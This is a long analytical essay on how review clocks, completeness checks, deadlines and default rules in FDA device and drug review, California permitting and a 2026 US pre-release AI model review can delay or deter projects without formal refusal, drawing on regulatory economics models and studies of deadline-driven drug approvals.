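# Procedural friction as a hidden veto: paperwork, review clocks and deadlines in drug, permitting and AI review

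## How a review can block something without refusing it

Many products and projects need official permission before anyone may sell or build them. A maker of medical devices applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a housing developer applies to a city, and officials decide. But an application can also fail without any decision. The agency may find the file incomplete and never begin its review. It may ask a question that takes the applicant half a year to answer. The applicant may run out of money or lose a buyer in the meantime, and give up.

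Procedural friction is the time, cost and uncertainty that a review adds, apart from its judgement of a project's merits. It becomes a hidden veto when it stops or reshapes a project that nobody has formally refused.

The political scientists Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the FDA's drug reviews in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They recall that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s accused the agency of taking too long over the drugs it approved, rather than of rejecting drugs. On this view, an agency makes policy by choosing when to decide as well as what to decide.

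The question now arises in AI review because of a US executive order of June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with the most capable AI models before developers release them to other trusted partners. De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it had not been defined when the 30 days start, on what grounds they can be extended, or what happens when they run out.

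### From filing to decision

In a 510(k), a type of device review named after a section of the law, a manufacturer argues that its new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, and its guidance describes how each step affects this review clock (FDA, 2022).

The manufacturer normally pays a fee and sends the FDA its submission in a valid electronic form. Within 15 calendar days, the FDA checks whether the file contains enough to review. If it does not, the agency lists the missing items and puts the file on hold, and the review clock does not start. Once the FDA has a version it can accept, it counts from the day that version arrived, so the clock excludes the time spent on earlier versions. Passing the check does not guarantee a favorable decision on the device, since reviewers may still find gaps later.

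A completeness check gives an agency considerable power, because the agency decides whether its own review clock starts. California has tried to limit that power over building projects through its Permit Streamlining Act. *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026) summarises the parts enforced by the state's Department of Housing and Community Development. A city has 30 calendar days to tell the applicant in writing what is missing, and if it doesn't, the application counts as complete. The city may demand only items that were on its published checklist when the applicant filed. When the applicant resubmits, the city may not ask for anything it left out of its first request. The applicant can appeal a finding of incompleteness, and if there is no final answer within 60 days, the application also counts as complete.

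The FDA aims to make its first substantive contact with a 510(k) applicant within 60 days. It can settle smaller questions with the applicant while the review clock runs. For larger ones, it issues a formal request for additional information, which stops the clock (lawyers call this tolling). The clock resumes only when the applicant has answered every question. If one answer is missing, the FDA treats the hold as unbroken since the original request. After 180 calendar days without a complete answer, it considers the submission withdrawn.

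A reset goes further and returns the clock to zero. In the 510(k) process, this happens when a manufacturer volunteers information that amounts to a new use or a new technology, because reviewers would have to start over. The manufacturer must then file a new submission and pay a new fee. In other systems, an applicant can reset the clock by withdrawing and resubmitting an application.

If time runs out before the review ends in a decision, a default rule determines what happens next, and that rule may be that nothing happens.

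### One question, three due dates

Suppose a review has a 90-day clock. On day 60 the agency asks a question, and the applicant answers 45 days later, on day 105.

Suppose an agency has 90 days to decide on an application, asks the applicant a question on day 60, and gets the answer on day 105. If the clock keeps running, the decision is due on day 90, fifteen days before the answer arrives. If the clock stops while the agency waits, it has 30 days left when the answer comes, so the decision is due on day 135. If the answer resets the clock to 90 days, the decision is due on day 195. The clock rule alone can move the due date by as much as 105 days.

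If the review clock keeps running while an agency waits for information from an applicant, the agency may have to choose between approving without the information and refusing because it is missing. California's act works this way once an application is complete. According to a memo from the California Water Boards, the state's water regulators, requests for additional information do not extend the deadline for final action. Yet under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, an applicant's failure to submit adequate information may be a ground for disapproval. A strict deadline, which seems to favor the applicant, can therefore lead to an open refusal when a looser one would only have caused a delay.

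Stopping the review clock while an applicant answers a request lets the review stretch without the agency missing its deadline. Under the FDA's 180-day limit for answers, an applicant who receives a request on day 60 of a 90-day review may answer as late as day 240. The decision is then due on day 270. Restarting the clock from zero also hides some of the agency's own review time. If the applicant answers the same request in 45 days, the decision is due on day 195, when the clock reads 90 but the agency has had the file for 150 days.

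Review length therefore needs two measures. Agency time is the number of days on the reviewer's clock, and total time is the number of calendar days from first filing to final decision. The gap between them can be large even where an agency almost never misses a deadline. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2025) covers the 510(k)s that its device centre received in fiscal year 2024. By the end of September 2025 the centre had decided 3,010 of them, 99 percent within 90 days of agency time. The average decision took 74.6 days on the agency's clock and another 68.2 days on the applicant's, for a total of 142.9 days. About a fifth of the decisions took 241 total days or more, and the slowest took 546.

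The FDA also has a goal, shared with the industry, for average total time, and it missed that goal for the same year's submissions. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, which includes a second FDA centre's files, gives an average of 139 days against a target of 124. Even this average slightly understates the wait, because the FDA's guidance counts total time from the receipt of an accepted submission and so omits any time the applicant lost at the completeness check.

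### When the clock runs out

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it, and note that it may be a real constraint or only a nominal one. Whether a deadline actually constrains a review depends largely on the default rule.

| Default rule | What follows if the agency has not decided in time | Whom silence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed approved | The applicant has its permission | The applicant |
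| Authority waived | This agency loses its say, but the applicant still needs any other approvals | The applicant, as far as this agency is concerned |
| Deemed refused | The application fails, often with a right of appeal | Opponents of the project, though the applicant gains a refusal to contest |
| Nothing happens | The review continues | The agency, and anyone content with things as they are |

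California's act uses the first rule, so a development project counts as approved if the agency fails to approve or disapprove it in time. A document from the Santa Barbara County Superior Court quotes a letter in which a city attorney admitted that the city had missed the act's deadlines and had held nine hearings on a project where the law allowed five. The city cancelled an appeal hearing before its planning commission, accepted the plans and agreed to process the building permit. This outcome favored the applicant over whoever had wanted the hearing. The risk of automatic approval also gives an agency a motive to refuse early, or to call an application incomplete before the clock can start.

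The 510(k) goal belongs in the last row. If the FDA has not decided after 100 days of agency time, it sends the applicant written feedback on the outstanding issues and an estimated completion date, which the two sides then discuss. The device stays off the market in the meantime. Yet the agency meets the 90-day goal almost every time, so something besides the default rule must keep reviewers on schedule. The FDA negotiates its goals with an industry that pays fees towards the reviews, and it must report its performance to Congress.

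The last row also applies only if the applicant has to wait. If a product may be sold during the review, the reviewer's silence helps the applicant instead.

### What the records leave out

Among the 510(k)s from fiscal year 2024 that the FDA's device centre accepted for review, about three times as many ended in withdrawal or closure as in refusal. The agency refused 139, applicants withdrew 228, and the agency closed 186 because it had not received complete answers to its questions in time. Another 41 submissions failed the first completeness check and, by September 2025, had either been closed or still not passed it.

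Not all of these are hidden vetoes. Some manufacturers will have withdrawn because the device did not work or because they expected a justified refusal. Others may have dropped the product for commercial reasons or left to prepare a better submission. The counts do not separate these cases from those in which the maker of a sound device could not afford to continue. The FDA's headline figures for 510(k) performance also exclude submissions that close without a decision. An agency measured this way could in principle improve its average by making review so burdensome that the applicants with the hardest files withdraw.

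Other losses never appear in an agency's records. A firm that expects a long review may not apply. To avoid a fight, a developer may cut a building from eight storeys to four before filing, and the city will then record a quick approval. Researchers have to look for such cases outside the files, for instance by interviewing firms or comparing places with different rules.

It is hard to tell who caused a delay, even from complete records. In the 90-day example, the 45 days between question and answer count as the applicant's. The applicant may have left out an essential safety test, or the reviewer may have overlooked a result on page 300 and asked for it again. The log would look the same in either case. A large share of applicant time may therefore result from poor applications, needless questions from the agency, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

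### Three kinds of delay

People who argue about slow reviews often have different delays in mind, with different remedies.

Some delays give the reviewer time to learn something that could change the decision, such as whether a device is safe or a building's foundations will hold. Carpenter and colleagues observe that time can also go into reflection, consultation and procedural thoroughness, so a file that looks idle is not always being neglected. If a delay is used to gather information, the results should show up in the outcome, for example as a changed design, a new warning on the label or a refusal that cites the new data. Questions should be concentrated on novel or risky applications, and decisions made after longer reviews should need less correction later than hurried decisions on similar applications.

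Some delay comes from lack of staff, and nobody learns anything about an application before a reviewer opens the file. If understaffing is the cause, simple applications should be delayed along with difficult ones, and waits should lengthen when filings rise or reviewers leave. More staff should shorten them, though not at once, since the effect depends on where the agency spends the money and how quickly new people become useful. Carpenter and colleagues note that legislators who punish a slow agency by cutting its budget may therefore make it slower.

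An agency may also use delay to avoid deciding. When approval would anger one group and refusal another, the safest course for the official who has to sign is to request more information. The signs would be questions whose answers could not change the outcome, new questions as soon as the applicant has answered the old ones, and longer waits for controversial projects than for technically similar ones that nobody opposes. Extra staff would do little to shorten those waits. California's ban on new demands at resubmission is aimed at this conduct, but it also prevents a reviewer who notices a real gap late from asking about it.

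To separate the three kinds of delay, a researcher would need not only start and end dates but also the text of each question, the dates on which someone worked on the file, how each answer affected the final decision, the office's staffing at the time, and what later happened to applications that disappeared. Agencies seldom publish all of this. One delay can also be of more than one kind. An overworked reviewer who has read only half the file by day 85 can ask a question to stop the clock, and may learn something useful from the reply. In the records, the agency appears to be avoiding a decision, but the cause is a shortage of staff, which a stricter deadline would not fix.

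## What theory predicts about delay, deadlines and incomplete applications

### Why a careful reviewer waits

Even a reviewer with ample time and no wish to avoid a decision may have good reason to leave an application open, since it can still be approved or rejected later and approvals are hard to reverse. A finished dam is hard to remove, and a regulator who withdraws a drug draws attention to the mistake of approving it.

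*Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) models this choice mathematically. A regulator receives evidence of a product's benefits steadily and in small amounts, but evidence of its dangers arrives in rare jumps, such as a case of severe liver damage. The regulator keeps a running estimate of the product's net value and approves the product when the estimate first crosses a threshold. Because approval is irreversible, the threshold includes the value of waiting for more information.

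The value of waiting depends on V², where V = 1/(1/s + t/σ²) is the regulator's remaining uncertainty, s is the uncertainty of the first guess, σ² is the noise in the evidence and t is time. If s and σ² both equal 1, V falls from 1 at the start to 1/2 after one period and 1/4 after three, so V² falls from 1 to 1/4 to 1/16. Other things equal, most of the case for waiting therefore comes early in a review. This applies to evidence that arrives steadily. Regulators learn more slowly about rare dangers, and a long period without reported harm may only mean that too few people have used the product.

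The risk of blame also pushes reviewers towards waiting. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives two examples. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to the drug in a contested memo. Critics of the FDA point to beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed the figure. Unlike patients harmed by Vioxx, who could name the drug, people who died for lack of a beta-blocker had usually never heard of it, so their families had no reason to complain to the FDA.

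Researchers have the same difficulty. Carpenter and Ting could measure wrong approvals through later safety warnings and market withdrawals, but did not try to measure wrong refusals statistically because it is almost impossible to know which drugs regulators everywhere wrongly rejected.

In an earlier model, from Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004), a regulator may delay a good product but always approves it eventually. A firm that runs out of money before then gets no benefit from the approval.

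### Procedure as a way to control an agency

Some delay comes from legislators rather than reviewers. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast extended their 1987 argument that politicians design an agency's procedures so that it will reach the decisions they want without their having to watch it.

They explain why politicians cannot simply correct the agency afterwards. Suppose two of three legislators agree on a pollution law, and the agency then carries out a different policy. The legislature must pass another law to restore the original bargain. But the agency has changed the starting point for negotiations, and one of the original partners may now get a better deal from the third legislator. The old bargain may therefore fail to pass even if everyone notices what the agency did and nobody's preferences have changed. Constraining the agency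 in advance is safer. In 1977, for example, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep a more elaborate written record when it made air pollution rules.

McCubbins and his co-authors use the term "veto gates" for the points at which somebody can kill a policy. Completeness checks, required hearings and a neighbor's right to appeal are all small veto gates. If legislators created them to protect neighbors, they may have wanted permits to be slow.

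Procedures may not help the people they were meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this for public consultation, using a reform of doctors' pay under Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose income than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. A claim that friction serves a particular group therefore needs evidence of who gained, as well as of what the legislature intended.

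Deadlines are another way for legislators to control agencies. Legislators delegate decisions because agencies know more than they do, so they can seldom write the right answer into the law. Gersen and O'Connell argue in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that this leaves legislators to regulate how or when an agency decides. But a deadline draws staff away from work that has no deadline, so an agency can meet every published target while its unmeasured work falls further behind.

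### What a deadline does to the reviewer's choice

A deadline should change little if the agency doesn't mind missing it. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites a government audit which found that the EPA had missed the legal deadline for 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act. Those deadlines were for writing regulations, which takes longer than deciding on one application, and the usual penalty for missing one was the risk of a lawsuit.

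When the FDA misses a drug review deadline, the penalty is mostly embarrassment. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explained that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to complain once a drug deadline arrives. That pressure helps explain why the agency meets its review goals even though the default rule doesn't penalize it for missing them.

Losing authority over a decision can be a severe penalty for an agency that wants to use its power over a project, but the threat has no effect on an agency that would rather stay out of the matter. Wu compares it to missing the deadline for a chore you never wanted to do and being told you may no longer do it.

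A missed deadline does not necessarily mean that an agency is unwilling to act. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat lateness as a management problem: officials schedule work according to their capacity and what is politically feasible. If so, a harsher penalty for missing one deadline might only delay other work.

Carpenter and Grimmer added a deadline to their model by giving the regulator a bonus for approving a product in time. The bonus lowers the threshold for approval until the deadline, when the threshold returns to its previous level. Approvals should peak just before the deadline, as the last products reach the lower threshold. There should be almost no approvals just afterwards, because every product still under review was below the lower threshold and now has to reach the higher one.

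A review deadline matters only for products whose review would have taken longer without it. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a dean's limit of 30 minutes per term paper. If professors already spent 15 minutes on each paper, nothing changes, but if they spent an hour, students may get worse comments. In *The Downside of Deadlines* (2009), Carpenter and Grimmer found that the effect of deadlines on regulators is highly non-linear. Cutting a year-long limit by a month might do nothing, while cutting it by another month forces many rushed decisions.

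The lower bar also lets in more bad products, since some that clear only that bar would have looked worse with further evidence. In the model, a larger bonus never reduces the chance of a wrong approval and may increase it. The risk is greater for products with rare but serious dangers. The deadline may still do more good than harm, because it also speeds up the approval of good products. That depends on how much patients gain from earlier access and how badly wrong approvals hurt them.

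Carpenter and colleagues point out that an agency weighing this trade-off sees a missed deadline at once, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, found a similar distortion in a model of an agency whose overseer can block its new regulations but can see only some of its work. The agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. By the same logic, a reviewer judged on how long reviews take will put speed ahead of the quality of the decision.

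### Why returning the file is cheap

Carpenter and Grimmer's bonus rewards only approvals. The FDA's goal for new drugs is to act on 90 percent of standard applications within a set period, and a refusal counts as acting. A reviewer under pressure should therefore behave differently under the FDA's goal than under the bonus.

Suppose the review deadline is today and the reviewer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the product is good. A wrong approval would bring the reviewer 10 points of blame, a wrong refusal 1 point and a missed deadline 2. Asking the applicant for more information counts as half a point, for the trouble of writing the letter and reading the reply. These numbers are invented, but their order follows from who gets blamed for what.

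| Choice on the last day | Expected cost to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Approve | 2.0 (a 20 percent chance of losing 10) |
| Refuse | 0.8 (an 80 percent chance of losing 1) |
| Miss the deadline | 2.0 |
| Stop the clock with a question, or return the file | 0.5 |

The reviewer sends the letter even though the product is probably good, because approval is the reviewer's best choice only when they are more than 95 percent sure that it is. If a reformer bans late questions, the reviewer refuses the product instead. To get more approvals, the reformer would have to increase the reviewer's penalty for wrong refusals or reduce the penalty for wrong approvals. Raising the penalty for a missed deadline from 2 points to 20 would not change the reviewer's choice.

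Wu proposes rewarding agencies that issue regulations on time by having courts review those regulations less strictly. Wu recommends this where speed matters more than other goals and the agency is short of resources, but not where the agency and Congress want different things. In the example above, less strict court review might soften the consequences of a wrong approval for the reviewer, who would then be more willing to approve. It would also remove one of the checks that catch bad decisions.

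### Incomplete files from both sides

Applicants can have reasons to file before they are ready. If the filing date sets their place in a queue or locks in the rules in force that day, an incomplete application now may be worth more to them than a complete one next month. Some applicants may also use the agency's list of missing items as advice. How much they gain depends on how the review clock works. The FDA starts the clock for a 510(k) when it receives an acceptable version, so a manufacturer that files too early gains no review time, though it may still get a useful list.

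Reviewers can nearly always find a gap in a thousand-page file. A reviewer who is running out of time has more reason to look for one, and may do so in good faith. The gap may be real, but a less busy reviewer might have settled it with a phone call.

Applicants' and reviewers' habits can reinforce each other. If applicants expect a letter listing gaps however carefully they prepare, they have little reason to spend another month on the application. Reviewers then come to expect incomplete applications and look for gaps before they read anything else. Both sides' expectations are correct, and neither side gains by changing alone. Another agency with the same rules might settle into the opposite pattern, in which applicants prepare carefully and reviewers read promptly.

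The cycle in which applicants submit incomplete applications and agencies search them for gaps is hard to break by constraining only one side. A fee for every resubmission discourages applicants from filing placeholders, but it also raises costs for honest applicants, who may concede a point to avoid having to resubmit. Limiting the agency to a single request for missing items protects applicants from repeated questions, but it gives some of them a reason to leave out an unfavorable document and hope the agency doesn't notice.

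### What repeated resets do to a product with a short life

A simple calculation shows how resets can stop a product that the agency would always have approved. Suppose each review cycle takes 30 days, after which the agency either approves the product or, with probability r, resets the clock. The average number of cycles is 1/(1−r), so the average wait is 30/(1−r) days. Once approved, the product earns $1 million a day until day 180, when a successor replaces it. The firm must commit $100 million when it files and cannot get the money back.

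With no resets, the firm waits 30 days, sells for 150 days and gains 50 million. If half of all cycles end in a reset, the average wait is 60 days and the expected gain is 20 million. If four in five end in a reset, the average wait is 150 days, which leaves 30 days of sales and an expected loss of 70 million. On this arithmetic, filing loses money on average once r exceeds 0.625, which corresponds to an average wait of 80 days.

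Calculating the loss from the average wait overstates it at high values of r, because this method counts a million-dollar loss for each day of delay past day 180, when the product would earn nothing anyway. The table gives the loss with and without this overstatement.

| Chance of a reset in each cycle | Average wait | Gain calculated from the average wait | Gain if earnings cannot fall below zero | Chance that approval comes too late to earn anything |
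|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days | +50 million | +50 million | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 days | +20 million | +21 million | 3% |
| 0.8 | 150 days | −70 million | −31 million | 33% |

With the correction, filing becomes unprofitable at an r of about 0.65 rather than 0.625. Above that point, a firm that cares only about its expected profit will not file, so the agency records neither a refusal nor a delay.

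This result assumes that the firm knows r, that r stays the same from cycle to cycle, and that resubmission costs nothing extra. It also assumes that the agency never finds a real defect, so the resets have no benefit to weigh against the loss. If resets sometimes caught dangerous products, that benefit would justify some of the lost filings.

The product's short life matters most. If the product could sell for ten years instead of 180 days, with everything else unchanged, filing would be profitable until r passed 0.99. The same process that would delay a long-lived product might therefore keep a short-lived one off the market.

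When the firm must commit its money also matters. If it could wait until approval to commit the 100 million, it could file at no risk and launch only if at least 100 days of sales remained. That would require approval within two cycles, which has a 36 percent chance when r is 0.8. If approval came later, the agency would still record it, but the firm would not launch the product.

### How firms choose what to file

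Real firms also differ in what they know about their products, so Carpenter and Ting's model gives the firm private information about its product. The firm can run up to two tests, and the regulator also sees the results. After each result, the firm can file, drop the product or, if it has a test left, keep testing. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only accept or reject.

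Suppose strong products have an expected quality of 0.30 and weak ones 0.20, with each estimate based on the equivalent of ten earlier tests. The regulator wants an expected quality of at least 0.32. One successful test raises a strong product to 4/11, or 0.36, and a weak one to 3/11, or 0.27. The regulator wants to approve only the strong product but cannot tell the two types apart.

If strong products make up at least 42 percent of those in development, the average product with one successful test meets the standard, and the regulator approves every product with one success. If strong products are rarer, the regulator may reject some of these applications, just often enough to deter some owners of weak products. Alternatively, all the firms may run a second test before filing, even those whose products were already good enough. Low confidence in the whole field then causes a delay that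 no review clock records, because it happens before anyone files.

Firms never submit most drugs for approval. Carpenter and Ting had reliable histories for 16,723 drugs that had gone beyond preclinical work, and firms had submitted 2,789 of them to the FDA, about one in six. The rest had been dropped or were in limbo. Many had presumably failed their trials, but firms also choose what to submit partly by guessing what an agency will do, so the agency decides only on drugs that firms have already selected.

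The model also predicts, surprisingly, that higher filing costs make wrong refusals rarer and wrong approvals more common. A firm that pays a lot to file must think well of its product, so the regulator can reject fewer applications and still discourage weak ones. It therefore approves a larger share of applications, including more weak products per application. Carpenter and Ting tested this on FDA drug approvals, using changes in expected approval time as a measure of filing cost. All four estimates were in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant.

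### When a burden screens out weak applicants

An older argument is more favorable to burdensome procedure. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) studied welfare benefits and used the word "ordeal" for a pure burden that people must bear to qualify. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. An application process that lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 will keep the second person away, and the benefit will go to the one who values it more. They suggested that tedious paperwork may sometimes screen applicants in this way. In a later paper on health care, *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser identified waiting time as the most common ordeal.

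The idea applies to product review if weak applicants expect to fail. Suppose approval is worth 100 million dollars to either of two firms, one with a strong product that has a 90 percent chance of approval and one with a weak product that has a 10 percent chance. Filing is worth an expected 90 million to the first firm and 10 million to the second, so an 11-million-dollar paperwork burden deters only the second. This works only because reviewers can tell the products apart. If they approved each product half the time, filing would be worth an expected 50 million to both firms, and both would file.

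The burden of applying also fails to screen for quality when profits differ for unrelated reasons, such as market size. An excellent treatment for a rare disease might earn only 10 million dollars. With a 90 percent chance of approval, filing is worth 9 million, so a company would not file if applying costs 11 million. A poor product with a market of 200 million and a 10 percent chance of approval is worth 20 million to file, so it goes ahead. The burden also selects for cash, because a start-up with a strong product and 5 million in the bank cannot file unless somebody lends it the rest.

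Nichols and Zeckhauser were explicit that a restriction must burden impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to serve. Waiting often fails to meet that condition. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of a cash-transfer scheme in Indonesia, notes that time spent applying costs the rich more money but may hurt the poor more. In the same way, a month's delay may cost a large company more in lost sales than a small one but bankrupt only the small one.

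A required safety test screens out dangerous products better than a queue does. A firm that knows its product is dangerous has more reason to avoid the test than a firm with a safe product, and even if it files anyway, the reviewer learns something from the result. A month in a queue delays both firms and gives the reviewer no information about either product.

### Predictions that records can test

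If penalties for lateness matter, approvals should pile up just before a deadline and drop off just after it. Carpenter and colleagues also compare these approvals with those at the same point in reviews from before the deadline existed, because a peak at ten months might only mean that the work takes ten months.

Drugs approved just before a deadline should also have more safety problems later. But difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might have more problems even if the deadline did no harm. Comparing last-minute approvals with drugs that took equally long to approve without a deadline is fairer than comparing them with drugs approved quickly.

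If returning a file is the easy way to meet a deadline, questions and refusals, as well as approvals, should cluster just before it. A ban on late questions should then lead to more refusals. If reviewers look for gaps to gain time, the same missing document should lead to a formal letter more often when the backlog is long. Placeholder applications from firms should cluster just before a rule change or cut-off date and be rare where filing early brings no advantage.

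The two theories of burdensome filing make different predictions about what happens when the burden is reduced. If the burden had been screening out weak products and reviewers didn't change how they judged applications, more of those products would be approved and cause problems. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator becomes more suspicious, and a smaller share of applications is wrongly approved.

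The reset model is harder to test because it concerns products that nobody filed. It predicts that short-lived products with large early costs will disappear first when resets become more common. In *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, Carpenter warns that most claims about regulators deterring firms lack a sound comparison. A company that drops a drug after the FDA rejects a similar one may be reacting to that decision or to the same bad trial results that led to it.

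## Statistical studies of decision deadlines

Much of the statistical evidence on review deadlines comes from studies of new drugs in the United States, where Congress introduced the deadlines on a known date and researchers can follow each drug's safety record for years after approval.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the late 1980s, the FDA took a median of 29 months to review a drug. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says this is why more than 70 percent of new medicines went on sale abroad first, and almost 60 percent had been on sale there for over a year before US approval. Slow review was probably not the only cause, since companies also choose where to apply first.

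The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and spend the money on staff. In return, the agency accepted time goals. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) lists these goals law by law. Priority drugs are those that treat a disease with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improve on existing products.

| Law | Goal for standard drugs | Goal for priority drugs |
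|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Act on 90 percent within 12 months, by 1997 | Act on 90 percent within 6 months, by 1997 |
| 1997 | Act on 30 percent within 10 months by fiscal year 1999, and on 90 percent by 2002 | Unchanged |
| 2002 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The FDA could lose fee revenue if it misses the 90 percent goal, because the fee program expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of dollars are at risk. The FDA's drug center had come to depend on this money as its staff grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

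A two-month review counts no more toward the goal than a 12-month one, and the agency can meet the goal even if one application in ten takes years. Once an application has missed the 12-month deadline, finishing it in month 13 rather than month 20 doesn't improve the agency's score for that year.

Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the new staff and the new deadlines arrived together, so the averages do not show how much each one sped up reviews.

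### Approvals move to the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied the effect of the deadlines themselves by examining the timing of 1,034 new drug approvals from 1950 to 2008, 484 for priority drugs and 550 for standard drugs.

They estimated the hazard of approval for each month of review. If 100 drugs are still under review when month six begins and the FDA approves 20 of them that month, the hazard is 20 percent. A hazard ratio divides one such rate by another. Hazards are more useful here than counts of approvals, because few drugs remain under review in the later months.

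For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard ratio rose about eightfold, from 2.1 in month four to 17.5 in month six, then fell nearly twelvefold to 1.5 in month eight.

For every month, the ratios for the periods before and after 1992 are reciprocals (0.057 and 17.479 in month six, for example), so they express the same comparison in opposite directions. A priority drug in its sixth month of review was about 17 times as likely to win approval that month under the deadline as a drug at the same stage before the deadline was introduced. The deadline made much less difference in month eight. The month-six ratio is almost twelve times the month-eight ratio, which supports bunching but does not mean that the FDA approved drugs twelve times as fast in month six as in month eight.

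The results for standard drugs are more persuasive because Congress moved their deadline. When the deadline was 12 months, the hazard of approval in month 12 was 11.7 times its level before the deadlines, while the hazard in month ten was only 0.4 times its earlier level. After the deadline moved to ten months, the hazard in month ten rose to 7.8 times its level before the deadlines. If approvals had bunched in month 12 only because a thorough review takes a year, the peak should have stayed there. However, the fall after month ten was less clear, and the difference from the following two months was not statistically significant.

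Smaller peaks also appear three months after the deadline, in month nine for priority drugs and in month 13 for standard drugs with a ten-month deadline. The authors do not discuss these peaks, which may come from an FDA rule that adds three months to a review when a company submits major new data late in the process. If so, some of the approvals that look late met an extended deadline.

### The dispute over safety

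In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug center, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline.

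The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues set out the agency's objections in a letter to the journal. Carpenter replied with a correction, a 151-page memo and the raw data. He admitted to having missed four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a US drug label, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005:

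| Version | Drugs approved near a deadline that had a severe safety problem | Other drugs that had one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Corrected | 15 percent (of 88 drugs) | 5 percent (of 226 drugs) |

The correction reduced the gap from more than fourfold to threefold but did not settle Throckmorton's point. In the corrected data, only 88 of 314 approvals, or 28 percent, came near a deadline, far from a vast majority. A drug the FDA turns down gets a new deadline when the company resubmits it, but Carpenter's team counted from the first submission. This may explain the low share, because an approval on the last day of a second review would look like one long after the deadline. If so, the comparison group also contains drugs that reviewers were hurrying to finish.

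In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues revisited the question in a study of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. Their models adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the company's record of past approvals and the number of drugs already available for the disease.

Most of the results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the corrected 2008 figures, a 15 percent risk means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.18, and a 5 percent risk means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.05. The first risk is 3 times the second, but the odds ratio is about 3.4. For rare events, odds ratios and risk ratios are almost the same. The 2012 paper sometimes describes its odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, which slightly overstates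 the risk ratios.

| Outcome after approval | Odds ratio for approvals in the last two months | Approximate 95 percent range, from the published standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinuation of a dosage form | 1.54 | Not statistically significant |

These drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The range for withdrawals is wide because withdrawals are rare. The data are consistent with either a modest or a very large increase, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

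Difficult drugs may be both slower to review and riskier, so the authors also matched drugs on observable characteristics. In another check, they compared approvals near the deadline with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992, and report that the comparison supported the main finding. Neither method can adjust for reviewers' doubts about a drug if those doubts don't appear in the data.

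Some evidence suggests how rushing could cause harm. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general who oversees the FDA, staff described rushing to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. The label tells doctors the dose, the risks and which patients should avoid the drug, so a hurried label can make a good drug more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about drugs reviewed under deadlines. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, that difference was significant in only one of two models.

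### Later studies disagree

Downing, Shah and colleagues had no part in the earlier dispute. Their 2017 paper, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, tracked all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Almost a third had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events as other products (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05).

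But products reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. If short reviews were dangerous in themselves, these products should have had more. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, which suggests that part of the excess near deadlines also comes from how difficult the drugs were to evaluate. Deadlines could still cause harm, because a reviewer who finishes early may have no more questions, while one who finishes in month ten may still have some open.

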